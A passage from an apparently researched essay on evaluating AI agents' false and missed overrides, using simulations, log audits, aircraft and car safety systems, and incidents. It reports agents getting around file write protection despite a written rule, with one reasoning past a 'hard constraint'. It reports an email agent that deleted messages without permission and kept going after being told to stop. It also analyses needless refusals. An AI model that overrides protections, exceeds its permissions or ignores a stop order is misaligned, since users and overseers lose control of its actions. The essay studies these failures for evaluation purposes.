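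EED Gym has no conversation to misread, because the simulated person consists entirely of equations. The robot chooses one of its seven responses to each command. The equations then update the person's trust, and the trust helps to determine which later commands the robot should refuse. In words, Kuzmenko and Shvai calculate trust as

new trust = (1 − leak) × old trust + gain after a safe outcome − loss after harm + gain after an explained refusal

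The equation has no term for refusing a safe command. If a robot refuses to carry an empty box across an empty room and explains why, the simulated person's trust rises as much as if the box had been full of acid. The robot loses only what it might have gained by obeying. If trust falls by 5% at each step and an explained refusal adds 0.05, a robot that refused every command and explained each refusal would approach the maximum trust of 1.0. The coefficients come from the vignette ratings, but the missing term could not be estimated from them because every command in the vignettes was risky.

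False overrides do have some cost elsewhere. A plain refusal lowers the person's mood, and the robot earns less reward in training if it refuses or makes no progress. But anyone who reads the trust score as a measure of whether people would accept the robot's refusals will be misled, as a comparison of four policies shows. (The number of unjustified refusals follows from the two columns before it.)

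| Policy | Refusals per episode | Justified | Unjustified refusals per episode | "Unsafe" score | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse above a fixed risk | 10.6 | 91% | 1.0 | 25.8% | 0.26 |
| Refuse above a risk that varies with trust and mood | 10.7 | 86% | 1.5 | 25.9% | 0.42 |
| Rule fitted to the vignette ratings | 10.8 | 87% | 1.4 | 24.9% | 0.52 |
| Robot trained by trial and error | 19.2 | 78% | 4.2 | 0.5% | 0.98 |

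The trained robot made about four times as many unjustified refusals as the fixed rule, yet ended with nearly four times the trust. It also caused far less harm, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Real people might have forgiven the refusals for the same reason, or they might have tired of four pointless ones in every episode. There is no way to tell from the simulation which would happen. The trained robot's trust level of 0.98 is also not ideal by the benchmark's own standard, because Kuzmenko and Shvai set 0.70 as a balanced level and penalise the robot in training for straying far above or below it.

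The "unsafe" score leaves out obedience that happened to end well, so the policy that always obeyed scored only 70.2%. Dividing the other scores by 0.702 roughly corrects for this and suggests that the fixed rule obeyed about 37% of risky commands, not 26%, and the trained robot about 0.7%. The fixed rule's other scores support the correction. Its F1 was 0.75 and 91% of its refusals were justified, which implies that it obeyed about 36% of the commands it should have refused.

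#### Which way the threshold moves

The reference labels in EED Gym depend on a threshold that moves with the simulated person's state:

threshold = 0.5 + a × (1 − trust) + b × (1 − mood)

Here a and b are weights that vary from person to person, and the result cannot go below 0 or above 1. The first two policies in the table refuse when the estimated risk is above the threshold, so raising the threshold makes them refuse less. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold, "biasing toward refusal", but their own rules imply the opposite effect.

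For a command with a risk of 0.7, with a set to 0.5 and mood ignored, a trust of 0.98 gives a threshold of 0.51, so the robot should refuse. A trust of 0.26 gives a threshold of 0.87, so the robot should obey. Under this rule, a robot that loses someone's trust by causing an accident should then take greater risks with that person, which is presumably unintended. Putting a minus sign in front of a and b would fix this.

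The published scores also fit the rules better than they fit the sentence. Based on each policy's refusals and F1, the fixed rule should have refused about 15 commands per episode and the trained robot about 21. More trust seems to have made more refusals count as justified. The scores don't prove this, because episodes of different lengths could produce the same pattern.

The simulated people's traits also control parts of the simulation unrelated to personality. A person's tolerance for risk sets the chance that a risky act ends in harm, and their impatience sets how noisy the robot's estimate of the risk is. So if a robot performs worse with the "risk-seeking" person, the reason may be that risky acts are more likely to cause harm in that person's simulations. To measure how people affect a robot's refusals, an evaluator would have to vary the person and the hazard separately.

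### Accepting a refusal, arguing or leaving

In a simulation, nobody really misses a train because the robot refused to leave the platform or gets hurt because it obeyed. With nothing to lose, simulated people seem likely to accept refusals too easily, and there is some evidence for this. *CustomerSim* (2026) found that simulated shoppers often accepted products that broke their own stated requirements. A simulated person like that would also be too quick to accept a safe but useless alternative from a robot.

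*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) directly compares simulated users with real ones. It uses 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot either challenged something the user had stated or explicitly agreed with it. Some of the challenges were refusals. Language models wrote the user's next message from the same point in the conversation, and another model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back. Huang ran the Claude models on only 200 of the conversations.

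| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Most of these simulated users argued more than people did. Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right. It pushed back against 21.1% of the challenges that a judge rated correct and 48.8% of those rated incorrect. Real users pushed back against 19.3% and 23.8%, respectively. Luna sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. In Huang's data, an "incorrect" challenge was often an unwarranted refusal, so Luna was in effect much better than people at telling a false override from a correct one.

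This could mislead a developer who is deciding whether an agent should give in when people object. Agent A from the earlier sections made 990 false and 90 correct refusals in 10,000 commands. If a false override counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed override as 20, A's errors total 1,190 units when it never gives in. If it gives in to every objection, the total falls to about 1,090 when people object as often as Luna did, but rises to about 1,300 when they object as often as Huang's real users. A developer who relied on the simulated test would therefore make the agent give in, which would increase the harm with real users.

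The calculation depends on who labels the challenges. With a second judge's labels for 144 of them, the penalty is about 1,160 with Luna and 1,180 with real users, so giving in would help slightly in both cases. Also, the conversations were ordinary chats, where a wrong answer seldom hurts anyone.

People can also respond to a refusal by leaving. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones whose purchases were on record. The simulations of people who bought something were fairly accurate, but the simulations of people who didn't buy kept talking when the real people had stalled or stopped replying. In Huang's data, too, real users left slightly more often after a challenge, while Luna stopped slightly more often after agreement. A simulation in which everyone keeps talking would miss the person who gives up on a robot and does the dangerous job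 by hand.

### Giving the simulated person a rank

A script may also state who the person is, and that can change whether the agent obeys. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) assigned pairs of language models unequal jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One model gave the other a request from a collection of unsafe prompts. The senior role made the request in half of the set-up, and the junior role made it in the other half.

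All six models complied more often when the requester was senior. GPT-4.1's compliance rate rose from 6.1% to 9.8%, and GPT-5's from 5.2% to 7.4%. The effect was weaker in some larger models. When GPT-5's instructions described the effect and told the model not to show it, compliance fell to 0.3% or less for both ranks.

The differences are small, and their exact sizes are uncertain because a language model classified the responses for compliance, and people agreed with its classifications in only about four out of five cases. Some of the prompts were also fairly mild, such as a request for a dirty joke.

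Every request in the study was one the model should have refused, so the results don't show whether a senior rank also reduces false overrides. Repeating the test with harmless requests would show whether it does.

We can only infer that rank would affect a robot in the same way. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), assigned status changed how much equally capable models deferred to each other, but it had no such effect when the weaker model had the higher status. The effect of rank may therefore depend on which models play the person and the agent. Evaluators should give the same orders under several ranks, or leave rank out of the script if they aren't studying it.

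### What simulation is good for, and how to check it

Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. If an agent wires money to a stranger because a simulated customer told it to, the agent has a fault worth fixing, whether or not a real customer would have used those words. Simulation also makes it easy to repeat a test. A developer can give an agent the same 5,000 commands before and after an update and see which decisions changed. Simulation provides much weaker evidence of how often an error will happen in real use.

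Programs can reproduce some features of people's behaviour. Sun and colleagues had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had language models repeat the tasks as "digital twins" of the same people. The twins took a similar number of turns and mostly matched the people on whether to buy, with an F1 of 0.9. That score is less impressive if most people bought something. If 80% did, a twin that always bought would score 0.89. Only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product, though a person who repeated the task might not choose the same one either. In tests of overrides, such twins might help to estimate how many people carry on after a refusal, but not to predict what a particular person will do next.

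Comparisons between agents are more reliable when every agent faces the same simulated user, and more so when the result holds with several simulated users. Jain and Sandhu found a 15-point spread for a single agent, which is larger than many differences between competing agents. Even a shared simulated user can favour one agent. If it gives every relevant fact without being asked, an agent that never asks questions will look as careful as one that does.

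Telling a model to behave more like a person does not reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulated customer to be less polite, which brought its results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of Nigerian participants. Training may work better. In a comparison by Phan and colleagues, the agent's success rate with specially trained simulated users was within 10.3 points of its rate with human users, while the gap was at least 14.9 points for every model without that training.

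Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison in simulation and then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. Researchers should report whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions stay the same. They should also use different people to improve the simulated user and to test it.

The human sample for overrides can follow the design of the mock crossing, with both safe and unsafe commands and a record of what people do after each refusal. The evaluator can then compare each error rate and each reaction with the simulated one. The sample should also include people who speak like the agent's future users.

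A small human sample can be enough to show that a simulated user is badly wrong. Suppose simulated people insist after half of all refusals and real people after a fifth. The simulation can be run enough times to estimate the first rate almost exactly, so responses from about 20 people would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. If the simulated rate were 27%, close to Luna's rate, the same chance would require about 300 people.

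## Records from machines already in use

The records of an agent in everyday use contain commands from people who want real tasks done, so they avoid the artificial mix of commands in a test and the odd behavior of simulated users. However, false overrides and missed overrides are not equally easy to find in these records.

An accident report can reveal a missed override, but when an agent refuses a command, as when a guide dog stays at the curb, there is no record of what would have happened if it had obeyed. Complaints reveal only the most irritating false overrides, and nobody knows what share of either kind of error appears in a company's files.

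### Auditing obeyed and refused commands

Reviewers can estimate the rates of false and missed overrides by checking random samples of refused and obeyed commands. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots receives 100,000 commands in a month and refuses 10,800 of them. The company records 9 accidents and 60 complaints about refusals that month. Reviewers draw 400 refused and 2,000 obeyed commands at random. For each command, they watch the recording up to the moment it was given and, without knowing what the robot did, decide whether it should have obeyed.

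| | Commands | Reviewed | Robot was wrong | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10,800 | 400 | 367 | 10,800 × 367/400 ≈ 9,909 false overrides |
| Obeyed | 89,200 | 2,000 | 2 | 89,200 × 2/2,000 ≈ 89 missed overrides |

The other 33 refusals in the sample were correct, which represents about 891 correct overrides among all the refusals. The robots therefore missed about 89 of 980 unsafe commands (9%) and refused about 9,909 of 99,020 safe ones (10%). Reviewers must scale up each sample before calculating these rates, because they checked one refusal in 27 but only one obeyed command in 45. The raw counts would give 5.7% for missed overrides and 15.5% for false ones.

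The company's files contained about one in ten of the missed overrides and fewer than one in a hundred of the false ones. False overrides were about 111 times as common as missed ones, but only about 7 times as common in the files.

The estimate for false overrides is fairly precise, at roughly 9,600 to 10,200. The estimate for missed overrides is based on only two cases, so the true number could be anywhere from about 11 to 320. Reviewing more of the riskier commands removes only some of this uncertainty. For example, a program might flag 5% of the obeyed commands as suspicious, and reviewers might find 18 missed overrides among 1,000 flagged commands and none among 1,000 others. The flagged group would then contain about 80 missed overrides, but the unflagged group could still contain up to 250.

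Reviewers who see only the robot's own recordings will miss anything its sensors missed. If the camera never captured an approaching van, they will label the crossing safe, so they should base some labels on another source, such as footage from a street camera. A refused order that a customer repeats three times should count as one case, or the most persistent customers will skew the false override rate.

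### A fighter aircraft that takes over from its pilot

Many fighter pilots have died by flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because they were disoriented or had passed out. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, projects the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

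The designers ranked their goals, as Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out:

1. Do no harm. The system should act only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

The designers ranked avoiding interruptions above preventing deaths because of experience with earlier systems, even though one crash does more harm than a great many needless pull-ups. According to an interview with the programme's manager in Air Force Magazine, the F-16 had already had six warning systems, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings were useless to an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. A system that would prevent every crash but is off for a tenth of flights prevents about 90% of crashes, fewer than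 one that would prevent 98% and always stays on.

Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, to show what pilots would tolerate. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the pilots also rated their anxiety, to catch times when they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The "nuisance budget" was the gap between the pilots' limit and the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. The programme's manager put the pilots' limit at about 1.5 seconds, and the engineers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

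Because the system acts so late, its records are also easier to interpret. A conscious pilot who can see the ground would nearly always have pulled up already, so an activation is good evidence that the pilot was not going to. Engineers can determine most of the rest of the reference label by calculating where the aircraft would have gone. Very few refusals by a household robot could be labelled so clearly.

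Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and the two totals probably date from different years. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that in more than eight years after the system was installed, the F-16 had no accident of the kind the system is meant to prevent. The saves and the absence of crashes are strong evidence that missed overrides are rare. However, Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively, in which case the system would have contributed to some of the danger it is credited with averting.

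There is less evidence on false overrides. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing with no failures. If those trials were independent, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2%, but that rate measures how often the system fails when triggered, not how often it triggers unnecessarily. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, write that some unwanted activations are expected even on military aircraft, because of technical limits and the demands of combat. The counts of saves don't include these unwanted activations.

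Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and Lockheed Martin mentions an override function. LeClair and colleagues, who studied how to bring the system to small civil aircraft, would require a manual disconnect that returns control to the pilot immediately. They also note that a fighter can pull up hard enough for the system to wait until almost the last moment, whereas civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g and may have to act earlier, on weaker evidence. Their early flight tests suggest that a choice of escape routes, such as a climbing turn, can partly offset this disadvantage.

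### Cars that brake by themselves

Automatic emergency braking acts against a driver who is heading for a collision, and US regulators use tests to set its tolerances for missed and false activations. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, issued in 2024 for new cars and light trucks, requires them to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 miles per hour. It also has two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a strongly radar-reflecting steel plate, like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars with room to pass. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test, which is roughly a quarter of a full emergency stop.

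These tests limit how hard a car may brake in two situations known to trigger false braking, but not how often it may brake needlessly on the road. A car could pass both and still brake for shadows under a bridge. Regulators deal with needless braking afterwards, by investigating complaints. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. That is about one complaint for every 6,100 cars, but many drivers never report a needless stop, and some who do may have overlooked a real hazard.

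Crash data give better evidence about missed overrides. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. Some of the remaining crashes are missed overrides, but in others the car braked too late or the road was icy, and an ordinary crash report doesn't show which of these happened. Drivers can usually cancel the braking by steering or pressing the accelerator, so an investigator needs the car's own data to tell whether the system never braked or the driver overruled it.

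For both machines, a tolerance for unwanted action was set without stating how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The Air Force measured how much unwanted action pilots would tolerate. The car regulators listed two situations in which braking is plainly wrong, which is easier to enforce but covers much less of what drivers encounter.

### What auditors can find in an agent's logs

Software agents' logs, unlike those of aircraft and cars, include the agent's instructions and often some written reasoning. *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that turns an agent's instructions into checkable rules and has a language model search the log for violations. For an airline's customer-service agent, it extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps.

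The researchers ran it on 424 logs of three older models doing tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 logs in which its results had earned a perfect score. Most of the violations were trivial. In 449 of the 723, the model wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity, which could matter a great deal.

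A count of broken rules includes both justified and unjustified violations. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know what the rule was for and whether it made sense in that case, and the log may not contain this information. *Willful Disobedience* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that developers' prompts rarely distinguish rules an agent must obey from advice it may ignore.

The tool is also poorly suited to finding missed overrides. It checks whether the agent followed its instructions, so an agent that carries out a harmful order can get a perfect score unless the instructions contained a rule against it. If the instructions require the agent to refuse certain bookings, for example, the tool can detect that the agent made one anyway.

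The tool costs about two cents per log, so a company could run it on every conversation and have people review only samples. Those samples should include logs that the tool passes, because at one threshold the score for following the rules on replies flagged only 48% of the logs in which the task had failed. People checked 13 of the flagged violations and found no false alarms, but the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. They checked only two logs that the tool had passed.

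#### Continuing a real session

Logs contain only the situations that happened to arise. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent, cut each one partway through and had a language model continue as the user. The model steered the session towards one of three temptations. Three agents each faced all three temptations in every session, for 900 audits in total.

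| Temptation | Share of sessions in which the agent gave in |
|---|---|
| Use a colleague's login after its own is rejected | 1–6% |
| Change files when the user has only asked questions | 6–31% |
| Get around the write protection on a file it needs to edit | 87–94% |

Nobody had told the agents in the last row to leave the file alone, so the high count doesn't show mass disobedience. They may have mistaken the protection for a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those sessions with a written rule that agents must not edit protected files or change their permissions. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never broke the rule in 100 sessions, though their true rate could still be as high as 3%. Kimi K3 broke it in 13. Most of the cases in the first log were therefore misunderstandings that a one-sentence rule could prevent.

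The 13 violations do not all look like decisions to disobey. In one, the agent tried to change the permissions by reflex, then reread the rule and left the file untouched. In another, which does look like a decision to disobey, the agent acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then reasoned that it had to get around it.

The low figure for the colleague's login has a different problem. It includes sessions in which the agent never came across the login and so had nothing to resist. A fair rate would count only the sessions in which the agent came across it.

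The continued sessions seem realistic. When a judge compared them with other real sessions, it picked them as more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that a model had invented from scratch. But the judge was the model that wrote the continuations, so it may have overlooked habits that a person would notice.

### The email agent that kept deleting

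On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), which draws on her posts, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its working memory. It began deleting emails and carried on when she told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

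The two failures here need separate explanations. If the first instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from, the agent could not have knowingly defied it. Under the definitions used here, the early deletions would then count as a failure to carry out a command, not a false override, however upsetting the result.

The ignored order to stop is harder to classify. The model may have read it and continued, which would be defiance. Or the software may have held the message until the current batch of work was done, so the model didn't see it in time. We can't tell from her account which happened, because both would look the same from the phone.

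When she later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". The reply shows that the agent could recognise the violation afterwards. Because her question had just reintroduced the instruction, the reply is very little evidence of what information the agent was using during the deletion.

An investigator could determine whether the agent defied the order to stop or overlooked it with a log of the exact text the model received before each deletion. If the log contains the order and the agent's reasoning mentioned it, the agent probably defied it. If the reasoning did not mention it, the investigator could rerun the session from that point many times, moving the order to a more prominent place in half of the runs. If the agent stopped in those runs, it had probably overlooked the order before.

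The remedy depends on whether the agent lost the instruction or defied it. If it lost the instruction, standing instructions should be stored where the agent can't lose them. If it defied the instruction, the agent should be retrained or lose its power to delete. In either case, the user needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent reading a message.

### How far the lessons carry over

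The need for a disconnect is the lesson from aviation that transfers most directly. The one LeClair and colleagues want in civil aircraft would give the pilot control at once, whatever the collision system has calculated, whereas Yue could only make a request through her phone.

The finding about nuisance in aircraft should also apply to agents that refuse commands, because it concerns how people behave. Someone who receives needless refusals all day will look for the setting that turns them off. *Willful Disobedience* makes the same prediction about developers who receive an alert for every broken rule.

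The practice of waiting until the last moment to intervene applies only partly to agents. An email agent can sort and draft freely and pause only before it deletes or sends, which leaves most of the work uninterrupted. But some harms build up gradually. An agent that reveals a little private information in each of fifty messages never reaches a point where the danger suddenly becomes clear.

The rule to do nothing when in doubt can mislead developers who copy it without thinking. When Auto GCAS cannot confirm that its data is reliable, it does not intervene, and the pilot keeps flying. An email agent that cannot confirm it has permission to delete emails should also do nothing, which in its case means leaving the emails where they are. If developers took "do not interfere" to mean "carry on with the task", the agent would delete them.

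The measurement method does not carry over to agents that take open-ended commands. Auto GCAS guards against one hazard, hitting the ground, which engineers can express in seconds and nearly everyone agrees pilots want to avoid. An agent that takes open-ended commands may face a doubtful payment and later a private medical file. The two hazards have no common unit, and people often disagree about what the agent should have done. Its developers can't set one threshold and verify it with 1,670 trials. They can pick out the few actions with a clear and serious hazard, such as deleting data or transferring money, and treat each much as engineers treated ground collisions. For everything else, they will have to audit obeyed and refused commands, with people supplying the labels.

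When a software agent refuses to run a command, its developers can often run the command in a copy of the system and see what it would have done. This gives software an advantage over aircraft, because field records normally leave out that outcome.
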